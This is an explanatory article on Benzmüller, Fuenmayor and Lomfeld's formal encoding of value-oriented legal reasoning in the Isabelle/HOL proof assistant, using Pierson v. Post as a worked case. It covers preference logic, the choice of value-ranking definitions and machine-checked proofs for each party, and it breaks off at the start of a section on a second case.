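# Benzmüller and Fuenmayor's value-oriented legal argumentation in Isabelle/HOL

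## The fox dispute, the problem of values, and the tools

Between 2020 and 2022, the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and David Fuenmayor and the legal philosopher Bertram Lomfeld wrote a theory of legal values in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks logical and mathematical proofs. They then used the program to derive rulings in two disputes over captured animals and to show which values each ruling rests on. The better known dispute is *Pierson v. Post*, which New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided in 1805 and which American law schools still teach.

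### The fox

Lodowick Post was out on vacant land with friends and a pack of hounds when he saw a fox and chased it. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, a young schoolteacher named Jesse Pierson was walking home, saw the fox run into a hiding place, killed it and slung it over his shoulder. Post demanded the fox, Pierson refused, and Post sued before a local justice and won. Pierson then took the case to the higher court, so his name comes first in the title. The computer models keep the original roles, with Post as the plaintiff and Pierson as the defendant.

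Both sides agreed that a fox is a wild animal, and that a person acquires property in a wild animal only by "occupancy", or taking possession of it. The court therefore had to decide only which acts amount to taking possession. Daniel Tompkins, writing for the majority in the Supreme Court of Judicature's *Pierson v Post*, began with the old treatises. Under Justinian's *Institutes*, a hunter who pursues or wounds an animal has no right to it unless he takes it. The jurist Pufendorf required bodily possession. Tompkins relaxed this somewhat. He thought a hunter also possesses an animal if he mortally wounds it and keeps up the chase, or if he has it in a net from which it cannot escape. Post had done neither. Tompkins wrote that the court also preferred the narrow rule "for the sake of certainty, and preserving peace and order in society". He reasoned that quarrels and lawsuits would follow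 if merely seeing or chasing an animal gave a right to sue.

Brockholst Livingston wrote a playful dissent, saying he would have left the question to sportsmen, without consulting treatises. His serious argument was that foxes raid farmyards, so killing them benefits the public and the law should encourage it. He argued that nobody would keep hounds and ride all day if "a saucy intruder" could carry off the fox at the end. Livingston proposed that a hunter who means to keep an animal acquires it once he is within reach of it or has a reasonable prospect of taking it. He also cited an emperor's ordinance that gave a beast chased with large dogs to the hunter and a beast chased only with beagles to whoever caught it, and he wrote that, for all the record showed, Post's hounds were "of imperial stature".

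### Why factors were not enough

Computer models of legal argument often describe a case by its factors, which are legally relevant features that an analyst abstracts from the facts, such as possession or malice. Each factor normally favours one of the parties. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner asked how much of a legal argument such descriptions can support. They compared *Pierson* with two English cases. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* the plaintiff, who made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond, won against a defendant who had scared them away with guns out of malice. In *Young v. Hitchens* a fisherman who had almost closed a net half a mile long lost to a competitor who sped into the gap, spread his own net and took the fish.

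Trevor Bench-Capon, in *The Missing Link Revisited*, a paper published in 2002, adapted their factors as follows.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v. Post* | none | plaintiff lacked possession; open land | defendant |
| *Keeble v. Hickeringill* | plaintiff pursued his livelihood; plaintiff's own land | plaintiff lacked possession | plaintiff |
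| *Young v. Hitchens* | plaintiff pursued his livelihood | plaintiff lacked possession; open water; defendant pursued his livelihood | defendant |

Suppose that *Young* is still undecided. The defendant cites *Pierson*, where the hunter had caught nothing either. The plaintiff replies that Post hunted for pleasure whereas he fishes for a living, and cites *Keeble*, where a man without possession won. The defendant answers that the duck hunter in *Keeble* owned his pond, and that he himself acted out of competition, not malice. These arguments don't settle the case. Bench-Capon made this precise by turning each past decision into a priority between the plaintiff's set of factors and the defendant's. These priorities remain consistent whichever side wins *Young*, so the two precedents give no ground for choosing.

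Berman and Hafner's remedy was to look at the purposes judges give for their decisions, and they challenged the field to represent those purposes alongside the factors. As far as Gordon and Walton knew when they wrote *Pierson vs. Post Revisited*, Berman and Hafner were also the first in AI and law to use the fox case, which has since become a standard benchmark.

Bench-Capon answered the challenge by ranking the values he found in the decisions: certainty in the law, economic prosperity and the enjoyment of property. The *Keeble* court had stressed that decoy ponds supply the nation's markets, so he inferred that prosperity outranks certainty. In *Young*, the same fish reach the same markets whoever lands them, so prosperity favours neither fisherman and certainty decides the case for the defendant. He cautioned that other rankings would also fit the decisions, and that the choice of factors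 strongly affects the outcome a model predicts. In *Pierson*, for example, the table lists no factors in Post's favour, yet a judge sided with him. Perhaps the analyst should have added a factor for the social value of hunting foxes.

Two further replies built on the same idea. Henry Prakken, in *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002), used an existing logic of competing arguments to express that a case should be decided a certain way because the decision advances certain values, and to compare conflicting precedents on that basis. Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, linked each factor to the party it favours and the value it serves. Lack of possession, for instance, favours the defendant because ruling that way discourages litigation. Past decisions then show which sets of factors are preferred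 to others, and therefore which values are preferred. A lawyer assembles these preferences into a theory that explains the old cases and yields an outcome in the new one. Bench-Capon and Sartor took this idea from the AI researcher Thorne McCarty, who held that a lawyer in a hard case must construct a theory "that produces the desired legal result" and then persuade an audience to prefer it to the opponent's. Two lawyers can build consistent theories from the same precedents and reach opposite results, so Bench-Capon and Sartor include both possible outcomes of *Young* in their starting material.

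It is not clear that the court of 1805 weighed one value against another, although Bench-Capon thought it did. Gordon and Walton, who reconstructed both opinions argument by argument, classified seven of the arguments as appeals to authority or expert opinion. They also pointed out that Tompkins never mentions Livingston's argument about protecting farmers. A model in which certainty defeats some rival value may explain the ruling well, but it is an interpretation, because it makes explicit a comparison that the majority opinion leaves largely unstated.

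### The authors and their papers

Before the project with Benzmüller and Fuenmayor began, Lomfeld had developed a general theory of legal values, arranged around the four poles of freedom, security, utility and equality. As the project's domain expert, he supplied the legal background, pointed out distinctions that the encoding had to respect, and assessed whether the results were adequate. The computer scientists supplied the logic and the software. Lomfeld's involvement gives some assurance that the encoded theory is the one he meant, but less that the theory is right about law, since he was assessing an encoding of his own theory.

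The work exists in several versions. The first is a working paper by Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, *Encoding Legal Balancing* (2020), and they discussed their early ideas at a workshop on models of legal reasoning that year. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor presented the technical results in *Value-Oriented Legal Argumentation in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) at ITP, a conference on interactive theorem proving, with *Pierson* as the only worked case. All three gave a fuller account in a preprint, *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (2020, last revised in March 2022), which adds the legal theory behind the encoding and a second dispute, *Conti v. ASPCA*. They published a journal version under the same title in *Logics* on 14 March 2024.

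Both the conference paper and the preprint quote McCarty's sentence about the desired legal result. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor thus place themselves in the tradition of Bench-Capon and Sartor, but they use different tools: proof assistants for higher-order logic. They knew of no other work that had applied these tools to legal argument, though they mention one early related effort.

### What the software does

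Higher-order logic, or HOL, is a typed logic of functions that goes back to the logician Alonzo Church in 1940. Every expression has a type, such as "individual", "truth value" or "function from individuals to truth values". A function of this last type amounts to a property, since it separates the individuals that have the property from those that lack it. HOL can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. It can therefore express that two things are equal if they share every property, which first-order logic cannot express in general because it quantifies only over individuals. The types prevent the paradoxes that unrestricted talk about properties would allow.

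Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant for higher-order logic. A user writes definitions, axioms, a claim and a proof of the claim, and the software checks every step of the proof. A successful check shows that the claim follows from the axioms and definitions, but not that those are true or fair to the facts of a lawsuit.

Such proofs are tedious to write by hand, and two tools in Isabelle automate much of the work. Sledgehammer passes the claim to automatic provers, which search for a proof. If they find one, Sledgehammer reports the premises they used and suggests a short proof, often a single line. Nitpick searches for small finite models, which are miniature situations in which a set of statements is true or false. By default it looks for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises hold and the claim fails.

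A toy example shows how Nitpick and Sledgehammer work together. Suppose the only premises are that Post pursued the fox and that Pierson captured it, and the claim is that the court rules for Pierson. Nitpick can produce a countermodel in which both facts hold and Post wins, because no premise connects capture with winning. Once the user adds a rule connecting them, Sledgehammer can find a proof. The user should then use Nitpick to look for a model in which all the premises hold. If none exists, the premises contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises prove everything, including a ruling for Post. Finding such a model shows that the premises are consistent, but failing to find a countermodel doesn't prove that a claim follows from them, since Nitpick may have missed one larger than those it tried.

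LogiKEy is the authors' method for building legal and ethical theories on top of these tools. It has four layers:

- L0, the base logic, is HOL itself. The statement that things are equal if they share every property belongs here.
- L1 holds the object logic, the logic in which one wants to reason about the subject. The authors chose a logic of preferences, in which one can say that something is true in a strictly better state, a state being a possible situation.
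- L2 is a domain language for law. It supplies expressions such as "stability, promoted in favour of the defendant".
- L3 is the application. It contains general legal knowledge, for instance the rule that stability outranks will when someone appropriates a wild animal, and the facts of the case, for instance that Post pursued the fox.

The step from L0 to L1 uses a shallow embedding, which defines the operators of one logic directly as expressions of another. A statement of the preference logic becomes the set of states in HOL in which it is true, and "A and B" becomes the set of states that belong to both A and B. Because the result is an ordinary HOL expression, Sledgehammer and Nitpick can work on it without modification. A deep embedding instead represents the formulas of the embedded logic as a data structure. This typically requires proofs by induction, which automatic provers handle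 poorly.

Only the base layer is fixed. If a case comes out wrong, Benzmüller and colleagues may revise the legal rules, the value theory or even the preference logic, and they report going through several such cycles. They call the end point a reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state reached by adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other. The aim is for the principles to entail the judgements. The historical judgement in *Pierson* has stood since 1805, so most of the adjustments have to be made to the principles and the description of the facts.

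### What the authors want from it

Benzmüller and colleagues' immediate aim is to produce rulings with logical justifications based on values. They want to verify "predicted legal case outcomes" and generate the justifications automatically. Their method is legal balancing, which decides a case by judging which of the competing values prevails in its circumstances. Other scholars, including Robert Alexy and Giovanni Sartor, have proposed models that quantify the weighing of competing reasons. Benzmüller and colleagues instead use rules that rank one value principle above another under certain conditions, without numerical weights. In their example, voluntary measures have failed during a pandemic, so health security outranks freedom of movement and justifies a compulsory lockdown.

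The work's longer-term aim concerns machines that act on their own. Benzmüller and colleagues argue that the legal and ethical controls on such machines should contain their knowledge as explicit formulas, which people and provers can inspect. The working paper describes a legally accountable "moral machine". The conference paper uses the more modest term "reasonable machines", which Benzmüller and Fuenmayor define as machines "capable of exchanging rational justifications for the actions they take". They consider value-oriented legal argument one step towards such machines, among many other challenges.

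## Turning legal values into a logic

### Lomfeld's scheme

Lomfeld arranges legal values on two axes. One runs from freedom, the value of the individual, to security, the value of the collective. The other runs from utility, an economic concern with welfare, to equality, a more idealistic concern with equal treatment and equal shares. He derived the scheme by comparing the justifications for legal outcomes in legislation, court decisions, textbooks and scholarship across different legal systems, at least Western ones. He intends it for every field of law.

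These four basic values are too abstract to help much in deciding cases, so each covers two value principles. Freedom covers will (individual choice) and responsibility. Security covers the stability of the social order and reliance (social trust). Utility covers efficiency (collective welfare) and gain (one person's benefit). Equality covers fairness (equal opportunity and fair procedure) and equity (equal distribution).

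The scheme doesn't rank these principles. Legal rules do that, and only under conditions. Benzmüller and colleagues write a rule in the form

(E₁ ∧ E₂) ⇒ A ≺ B

which means that B outweighs A if E₁ and E₂ are true. In their lockdown example, E₁ is the pandemic, E₂ the failure of voluntary measures, A freedom of movement and B health security. Freedom of movement loses here but remains a valid principle, and it may win under other conditions. Either side of the comparison may also combine several principles, written A ⊕ B and read "A together with B".

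Lomfeld did not specify how principles combine, and he did not need to define "outweighs" mathematically, but a computer needs exact definitions of ⇒, ≺ and ⊕. For ⇒ the team used the ordinary "if … then" of classical logic, so a rule applies whenever its conditions hold, even if a more specific rule points the other way. They also defined a conditional that allows exceptions, roughly "in the best states where A is true, B is true", but did not need it for their cases. Defining ≺ and ⊕ took more work.

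### A logic of better and worse states

Benzmüller and Fuenmayor started from a logic that Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy published in 2009 in *Everything Else Being Equal*. It assumes a set of states and a betterness ordering, written w ⪯ v when state v is at least as good as state w. Every state is at least as good as itself, and if w ⪯ v and v ⪯ u, then w ⪯ u. Two states may be incomparable. A state v is strictly better than w, written w ≺ v, if w ⪯ v but not v ⪯ w.

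Two operators then describe what is true further up the ordering:

- ◇≺A is true in a state if A is true in some strictly better state.
- □≺A is true in a state if A is true in all strictly better states.

Suppose there are three states, with 1 ≺ 2 ≺ 3, and A is true only in state 3. In state 1, ◇≺A is true because of state 3, but □≺A is false because state 2 is also better and lacks A. In state 2, both are true. No state is strictly better than state 3, so in state 3 ◇≺A is false and □≺A is vacuously true.

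Benzmüller and colleagues suggest reading □≺A as "A is recommended" and ◇≺A as "A is permissible". On that reading, everything is recommended and nothing is permissible in state 3. An axiom stating that every state has a strictly better one would rule this out. They mention this axiom as an option but do not adopt it.

They chose this 2009 logic because it can express preferences between statements, which Lomfeld's rules require, and because they had already automated similar logics successfully. The logic can also express preferences "all other things being equal". They encoded that part too, but did not use it in the court cases.

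The shallow embedding takes only a few lines. It represents each statement's set of states as a function from states to truth values. In the definitions below, "λw." means "the function that takes a state w to":

- A ∧ B is λw. (A w and B w)
- ◇≺A is λw. (there is a v with w ≺ v and A v)
- □≺A is λw. (for every v, if w ≺ v then A v)

A statement is valid if it is true in every state. These definitions aren't specific to Isabelle, so the encoding should transfer easily to other proof assistants. As far as the authors knew, nobody had implemented this preference logic before.

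Benzmüller and Fuenmayor argue on paper, from earlier results about similar logics, that a formula is valid in their embedding exactly when it is valid in the original logic. They also used Isabelle to derive axioms of the 2009 logic and recheck its published results. Nearly all of the results held, but Nitpick found countermodels to a few claims.

### Which statement is better?

The ordering compares states, but a legal rule compares statements, such as "stability holds for the defendant", which may each be true in many states. There are four ways to lift the ordering from states to statements, depending on whether one considers every state or some state in which each statement is true. In the names of these versions, E stands for "exists" and A for "all".

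| Pattern | A ≺ B is true when | Strengthening the winner | Weakening the loser | Transitivity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE | some A-state has a strictly better B-state | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| EA | some B-state is strictly better than every A-state | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| AE | every A-state has a strictly better B-state | passes | passes | passes | passes |
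| AA | every B-state is strictly better than every A-state | fails | passes | fails | passes |

Each pattern also has a non-strict version, with "at least as good" in place of "strictly better", which makes eight candidates. The last four columns give the results of tests that Benzmüller and Fuenmayor used to choose among them:

- Strengthening the winner: if B outweighs A, then B together with C also outweighs A. The converse should not hold in general.
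- Weakening the loser: if B outweighs A together with C, then B outweighs A alone. Again the converse should not hold in general.
- Transitivity: if B outweighs A and C outweighs B, then C outweighs A.
- Union: if A outweighs B and also outweighs C, then A outweighs B together with C.

They required the first two and treated union as optional. For the moment, read "together with" as "or".

Three states are enough to eliminate EE and AA. Let 1 ≺ 2 ≺ 3 again, with reliance true only in state 1, will only in state 2 and stability only in state 3. Stability outweighs will under all four patterns. Adding reliance as a second reason on the winning side gives "stability or reliance", which is true in states 1 and 3. Since state 1 is worse than state 2, "stability or reliance" no longer outweighs will under AA.

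EE fails on the other side of the comparison. Under EE, will outweighs "stability or reliance" because will-state 2 is better than reliance-state 1. Removing reliance from the losing side should leave will outweighing stability alone, but no will-state is better than state 3. EE also breaks transitivity here. Will and "stability or reliance" each outweigh the other, so will would have to outweigh itself, but it doesn't. AA breaks transitivity only when the middle statement is true in no state. Fairness is true in none of the three states, so under AA reliance trivially outweighs fairness and fairness trivially outweighs stability, yet reliance doesn't outweigh stability.

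Separating EA from AE requires a fourth state and some incomparable states. Let will be true only in state 1, reliance only in state 3, and stability in states 2 and 4. Suppose that 1 ≺ 2 and 3 ≺ 4, and that no other two states are comparable. Under EA, stability outweighs will because of state 2 and outweighs reliance because of state 4, but it doesn't outweigh "will or reliance" because no single stability-state is better than both 1 and 3. Under AE, stability does outweigh "will or reliance", because 1 and 3 each have a better stability-state, and these can be different. If all states were comparable, this would also hold under EA, because the better of states 2 and 4 would be better than both 1 and 3.

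The same four states show another advantage of AE. The logic's own operators can express it as "in every state, if A then ◇≺B", which restates its definition. The corresponding formula for EA is "some B-state has no A-state at least as good as it". State 2 satisfies this for stability against "will or reliance", although it isn't better than state 3, so the formula and the definition aren't equivalent. Isabelle's provers confirmed that the two are always equivalent for EE and AE, and that they are equivalent for EA and AA when all states are comparable. During this work, Benzmüller and Fuenmayor found that the 2009 paper had formulated the non-strict EA pattern wrongly.

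Benzmüller and colleagues chose the strict version of AE, partly because the literature documents its behaviour well and partly because it can also be used to define the softer conditional. They say they have no strong opinion on whether transitivity or union is correct for values. Their choice is sensible for automation, but Lomfeld's theory does not require it.

AE also has consequences a lawyer might not expect. The worst B-states don't affect it, so stability can outweigh will even if stability also holds in the worst state. If will holds nowhere, every principle outweighs it. In an endless chain of ever better states that all satisfy A, A outweighs itself. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who studied a close variant of AE, added a condition to exclude this, but the legal encoding omits that condition.

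AE also affects how conditions in legal rules work. It compares all the A-states in a model with all its B-states, so A ≺ B is either true in every state or false in every state. Suppose one state contains a pandemic in which voluntary measures have failed. The lockdown rule then makes health security outweigh freedom of movement throughout the model, including in states without a pandemic. The context that determines a ranking is therefore the whole model. This does little harm if each model describes a single dispute, but it would matter in a model meant to hold several kinds of situation.

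### From sets of values to sets of states

To apply the preference logic, the team needed each value principle to be a statement, true in some states and false in others. To combine principles and detect clashes between them, they wanted each to be a set of basic values. They chose two basic values for each principle, from neighbouring poles of Lomfeld's diagram:

| Set of basic values | Value principles |
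|---|---|
| freedom, utility | will, gain |
| security, utility | stability, efficiency |
| security, equality | reliance, equity |
| freedom, equality | responsibility, fairness |

Lomfeld's eight principles thus become four sets. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor acknowledge that this simplification makes some principles identical, such as stability and efficiency, but consider it sufficient for their cases. The encoding can't express that efficiency outweighs stability for the same party, because that would mean a principle outweighing itself, but it can express that efficiency for the plaintiff outweighs stability for the defendant, because every basic value is labelled with one of the parties. To separate all eight principles, they propose adding a third axis or taking into account the order in which a principle combines its basic values.

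Benzmüller and Fuenmayor map sets of values to sets of states using formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that relates objects to their attributes. Here the objects are states and the attributes are basic values. A relation records which values hold in which states, and they informally read a value that holds in a state as a reason for that state to obtain. For a set of values P, the statement P↓ is true in exactly those states where every value in P holds. A second operator maps a set of states to the values they all share. The two operators form a Galois connection, which means that P is contained in the values shared by a set of states exactly when P↓ is true in all of those states. Enlarging a set of values or states can therefore only shrink the set it maps to. Isabelle proved the standard properties of a Galois connection for these definitions.

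The team identified two candidates for A ⊕ B. The first, (A ∩ B)↓, contains the states where all the basic values shared by A and B hold. The second, A↓ ∨ B↓, contains the states where A holds or B holds. Stability and will share only utility, so the candidates differ in a state where only utility holds.

| Values that hold for the party | Stability | Will | Shared values: (A ∩ B)↓ | Either one: A↓ ∨ B↓ |
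|---|---|---|---|---|
| security, utility | true | false | true | true |
| freedom, utility | false | true | true | true |
| utility | false | false | true | false |
| security, freedom, utility | true | true | true | true |

The team chose "either one" and presents the choice as illustrative, but there are good reasons for it. Principles from opposite corners of the diagram share no basic value, so under the shared-values definition their combination is the empty set of values, which holds in every state. In Benzmüller and colleagues' example, reliance together with gain outweighs stability. "Reliance together with gain" would then be true everywhere, and the claim would mean only that every stability-state has some strictly better state. The shared-values definition also fails the union test, even with AE. A state where only utility holds counts towards "stability together with will", and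 it may have no better state of the required kind even if every stability-state and every will-state has one.

The encoding therefore expresses "together with" as "or" rather than the "and" an ordinary reader would expect, because "and" fails the test of strengthening the winner. In the three-state example, stability outweighs will, but "stability and reliance" is true in no state, so it cannot outweigh anything that is true in some state.

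Two principles joined by "or" can outweigh a third that neither outweighs alone. Suppose stability holds in two states. A state with reliance is better than the first, a state with responsibility is better than the second, and no other pairs of states are comparable. Then "reliance or responsibility" outweighs stability, but neither principle does so alone. This gives one answer to Bench-Capon and Sartor's question of whether several less important values can together overcome a more important one. It is an odd way for values to combine, though, because no state in the example has both reliance and responsibility. The better state has reliance in one case and responsibility in the other, so the weights of the two principles are never added.

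The definitions also do not tie a state's rank to the values that hold in it, so a state where every value holds for both parties may rank below one where none does. Only the axioms that the modeller adds for particular rules and facts link the two.

### Promotion and conflict

The language still needs a way to connect a court's decision to a value. Benzmüller and colleagues add a statement that the court rules for a given party, with an axiom that exactly one party wins. They then define what it means for a decision D, given facts F, to promote a principle P. Promotes(F, D, P) holds when the following formula is true in every state:

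F → □≺(D ↔ ◇≺P↓)

Let F be "the defendant has possession", D "the court rules for the defendant" and P "stability for the defendant". The formula requires that if the defendant has possession in a state, then in every strictly better state the court rules for the defendant if and only if stability for the defendant holds in some even better state. If no state is strictly better than the current one, the formula is true whatever D and P are.

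The formula requires that the decision hold if and only if the value can be observed. This differs considerably from the everyday meaning of "promote", since the decision need not bring the value about, and the value need not even hold in the state where the court decides. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor take the admissibility of promoting the value both to entail the decision and to justify it. Because of the "if and only if", when the same facts make one ruling promote two principles, then in every strictly better state either both principles must be reachable or neither.

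Benzmüller and colleagues reached this definition after many rounds of encoding and debugging the wild-animal cases. Its success in those cases is therefore weak evidence that it captures promotion in general.

They use a simpler definition for value conflict. A party is in conflict in a state if all four basic values hold for that party in that state. Stability and responsibility together produce a conflict, because they combine security and utility with freedom and equality. Reliance and will together also produce a conflict. Isabelle's provers confirmed both results. Nitpick found countermodels to the claims that will and stability together produce a conflict, and that opposed principles produce one when they belong to different parties.

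Benzmüller and Fuenmayor kept value conflict separate from logical contradiction, because a contradiction would let the provers derive any ruling. Nitpick found a model with one state in which all four values hold for the plaintiff without contradiction.

The test with will and stability also shows a difference between the encoding and Lomfeld's diagram. Will includes freedom and stability includes security, and the diagram puts freedom and security at opposite ends of one axis. A party for whom both principles hold has freedom, security and utility, but in the encoding these values don't conflict unless equality also holds.

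## Stating the cases and proving a ruling

Each argument has its own Isabelle file, which imports a shared file of general knowledge and adds one party's theory and facts. Benzmüller and colleagues put little more in the shared file than their cases need, and they expect a realistic system to draw on much larger bodies of legal knowledge.

### Rules, factors and links

The shared file begins with kinds of situation, such as the appropriation of a wild animal or of a domestic animal. Each kind is a single statement that has no inner structure and is true or false in a state. Axioms relate the kinds to each other, for instance by ruling out a situation that is an appropriation of both a wild animal and a domestic one.

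Four rules then rank value principles. In the table, p is the plaintiff, d is the defendant, x is either party and y is x's opponent. STABˣ means that stability holds for x, and WILLˣ, RELIˣ and RESPˣ mean the same for will, reliance and responsibility.

| Rule | Condition | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | someone appropriates an animal | STABᵖ ≺ STABᵈ |
| R2 | someone appropriates a wild animal | WILLʸ ≺ STABˣ |
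| R3 | someone appropriates a domestic animal | STABʸ ≺ RELIˣ ⊕ RESPˣ |
| R4 | y acts out of malice and x is the owner | STABʸ ≺ RESPˣ ⊕ RELIˣ |

Under R2, stability for one party outweighs the other party's will to have the animal. For domestic animals, reliance and responsibility together outweigh stability under R3. Benzmüller and colleagues describe R1 to R3 as defaults, which settle a case when no precedent or statute supplies a more specific rule. They use "default" only in its everyday sense, because the encoding has no mechanism for setting a default aside.

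R4 is modelled on *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, a case about a duck pond. Chief Justice Holt held Hickeringill liable for hindering another man's livelihood, and added that he could lawfully have lured the ducks away with a decoy of his own. R4 keeps the malice and the ownership but omits the livelihood, which was central to Holt's reasoning. "Owner" is also used inconsistently. Benzmüller and colleagues explain R4 in terms of owning the land, but a comment in their file defines the factor as owning the disputed object, which is how they use it for the parrot in *Conti*. None of their arguments relies on R4.

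The file has five factors: owning the object, possessing it, intending to possess it, being responsible for its maintenance, and acting out of malice. The axioms say very little about them, only that the two parties cannot both own the object or both possess it. Five links connect the factors to rulings and values through the "promotes" formula:

- F1: Promotes(Intent x, For x, WILLˣ). If x intends to possess the animal, a ruling for x promotes will for x.
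- F2: If x acts out of malice, a ruling for the opponent promotes responsibility.
- F3: Promotes(Poss x, For x, STABˣ). If x possesses the animal, a ruling for x promotes stability for x.
- F4: If x is responsible for maintaining the animal, a ruling for x promotes responsibility for x.
- F5: If x owns the animal, a ruling for x promotes reliance for x.

The last axioms are about animals. Foxes (W5) and parrots (W6) are animals, free-roaming animals that are not pets are not domestic (W7), and pet animals are domestic (W8). Nitpick found a four-state model of the whole file, so its axioms are consistent.

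### The argument for Pierson

Pierson's theory has three parts:

- If someone captures the animal and it is not domestic, the situation is an appropriation of a wild animal.
- Whoever pursues the animal intends to possess it.
- Whoever captures the animal possesses it.

His facts are that the animal is a fox, roams free and is not a pet, and that Post pursued it and Pierson captured it. The theory must be true in every state, but the facts need only be true in the state of the dispute.

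Before the proof starts, the theory for Pierson already settles the question on which Tompkins and Livingston disagreed, because under it capture gives possession and pursuit gives only an intention.

Benzmüller and colleagues wrote out the proof in Isar, Isabelle's language for proofs that people can read. It has eight steps.

| Step | In words | Formula | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has appropriated a wild animal. | appWildAnimal | Pierson's theory and facts, W5, W7 |
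| 2 | Stability for Pierson outweighs will for Post. | WILLᵖ ≺ STABᵈ | step 1, R2 |
| 3 | If will for Post holds in some strictly better state, then stability for Pierson also holds in some strictly better state. | ◇≺WILLᵖ → ◇≺STABᵈ | step 2 |
| 4 | In every strictly better state, the court rules for Post if and only if will for Post holds in some still better state. | □≺(For p ↔ ◇≺WILLᵖ) | F1, Post's pursuit |
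| 5 | In every strictly better state, the court rules for Pierson if and only if stability for Pierson holds in some still better state. | □≺(For d ↔ ◇≺STABᵈ) | F3, Pierson's capture |
| 6 | In every strictly better state, will for Post or stability for Pierson holds in some still better state. | □≺(◇≺WILLᵖ ∨ ◇≺STABᵈ) | steps 4 and 5, exactly one party wins |
| 7 | In every strictly better state, stability for Pierson holds in some still better state. | □≺◇≺STABᵈ | steps 3 and 6 |
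| 8 | In every strictly better state, the court rules for Pierson. | □≺(For d) | steps 5 and 7 |

Step 3 applies the ranking of values to states better than the current one. Suppose will for Post holds in one such state, v. By step 2, there is a state u, better than v, in which stability for Pierson holds. Betterness is transitive, so u is also better than the current state.

Suppose the court ruled for Post in some strictly better state. By step 4, will for Post would hold in a still better state. By step 3, stability for Pierson would then also hold in a still better state, and by step 5 the court would have to rule for Pierson. Only one party can win, so the court cannot rule for Post there. The reverse argument fails because the premises do not lead from stability for Pierson back to will for Post.

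Benzmüller and Fuenmayor read the result as an obligation or recommendation to rule for Pierson. They add that these premises, which they chose to suit Pierson, do not support an analogous argument for Post.

Sledgehammer found a proof without the eight steps and suggested this line:

`by (smt F1 F3 ForAx R2 W5 W7 other.simps tSBR)`

The proof method `smt` calls an automatic solver, and the other names are the premises it needs. `ForAx` is the axiom that exactly one party wins, `other.simps` defines each party as the other's opponent, and `tSBR` is the transitivity of strict betterness. R2 is the only ranking rule among the premises, so a lawyer who wants to attack the general rules behind the ruling can start with R2.

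The list omits some of what the ruling depends on. It leaves out Pierson's theory and facts because they are part of the theorem itself, which has the form "if this theory holds, then wherever these facts are true, the ruling follows". It also leaves out the definitions of "outweighs" and "promotes", which Benzmüller and Fuenmayor introduced as abbreviations that Isabelle expands automatically. A lawyer who thinks "promotes" means something else in law could not tell from the list that the ruling depends on this definition.

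Benzmüller and colleagues then ran three checks with Nitpick, each with three states:

- Pierson's theory and facts are consistent with the general knowledge.
- They remain consistent if the court rules for Pierson in every state and neither party is in value conflict.
- They also remain consistent if the court rules for Post in every state, again without value conflict.

The last result is consistent with the theorem in Pierson's favour because the theorem concerns only strictly better states. A finite model of these premises has no such states, since if it had one, step 7 would require an endless series of them.

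### The argument for Post

Post's lawyer needs a different theory. Benzmüller and colleagues built one by distinguishing the case from the ones a rule covers and by proposing a new rule that would overrule the old one. Both moves are familiar in case law.

Post's side distinguishes the case by arguing that a fox is no longer free-roaming when a professional hunter is chasing it vigorously with large dogs and hounds. In the encoding, his side omits the facts that the fox is free-roaming and not a pet. It also omits the part of Pierson's theory that classifies the situation as an appropriation of a wild animal, so R2 does not apply.

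Post's side cannot just add a better rule to those premises, because R2 would still apply and Pierson's proof would remain valid.

The new rule concerns hunting, a kind of situation that the general knowledge does not contain. Writing EFFIˣ for efficiency for x, Post's side adds three premises:

- If a hunter pursues the animal, the situation is one of hunting.
- In a hunting situation, STABʸ ≺ EFFIˣ ⊕ WILLˣ. Efficiency together with will for one party outweighs stability for the other.
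- In a hunting situation, if x is a hunter, a ruling for x promotes efficiency for x.

The remaining facts are that the animal is a fox, Post is a hunter, Post pursued the fox and Pierson captured it. Post's side also accepts, from Pierson's theory, that pursuit shows an intention to possess and that capture gives possession.

The proof resembles Pierson's, with the ranking reversed. If stability for Pierson holds in some strictly better state, then efficiency or will for Post also holds in one. A ruling for Pierson in a strictly better state would therefore bring one of Post's values within reach, and either of them would require a ruling for Post. The result is □≺(For p): the court rules for Post in every strictly better state. Sledgehammer again supplied a one-line proof, which took about 20 seconds according to a comment in the file:

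`by (smt F1 F3 ForAx tBR SBR_def other.simps)`

`tBR` is the transitivity of the betterness ordering, and `SBR_def` is the definition of "strictly better". The list contains none of the rules R1 to R4. The ranking that decides the case, which is the most disputable premise in the argument, is missing from the list because it is part of Post's own theory and so belongs to the theorem's statement.

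That premise has some support in the dissent, since Livingston thought that killing foxes benefits the public. But he proposed that a hunter with a reasonable prospect of taking an animal has already acquired it. The encoded argument is that Pierson alone possesses the fox, but that other considerations outweigh his possession. It also makes Post a professional hunter, so that the rule can protect hunters' labour, although earlier models of the case treated him as hunting for pleasure. Benzmüller and colleagues present this as a possible argument for Post, and it differs considerably from Livingston's.

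The hunting rule also shows a problem with treating efficiency and stability as the same set of basic values. R1 ranks stability for the plaintiff below stability for the defendant. If the dispute counted as an appropriation of an animal, R1 would therefore rank Post's efficiency below Pierson's stability. This doesn't happen in Post's file, but only because none of his premises classifies the dispute that way, though a court surely would, since the dispute is over who gets a dead fox.

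The consistency checks had the same outcome as before, this time with two states. Nitpick found models of Post's premises alone, of the premises with a ruling for Post, and of the premises with a ruling for Pierson. The models with a ruling contain no value conflict for either party.

Isabelle thus verifies that each side's ruling follows from that side's premises, but it cannot determine whether the fox was roaming free or under pursuit by a hunter. Someone who accepted both sets of premises could derive both rulings, which would then both hold in every strictly better state. Since no state can satisfy both rulings, there could be no strictly better state. A judge still has to decide which description of the chase to adopt and whether the law should contain a hunting rule.

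### The escaped parrot

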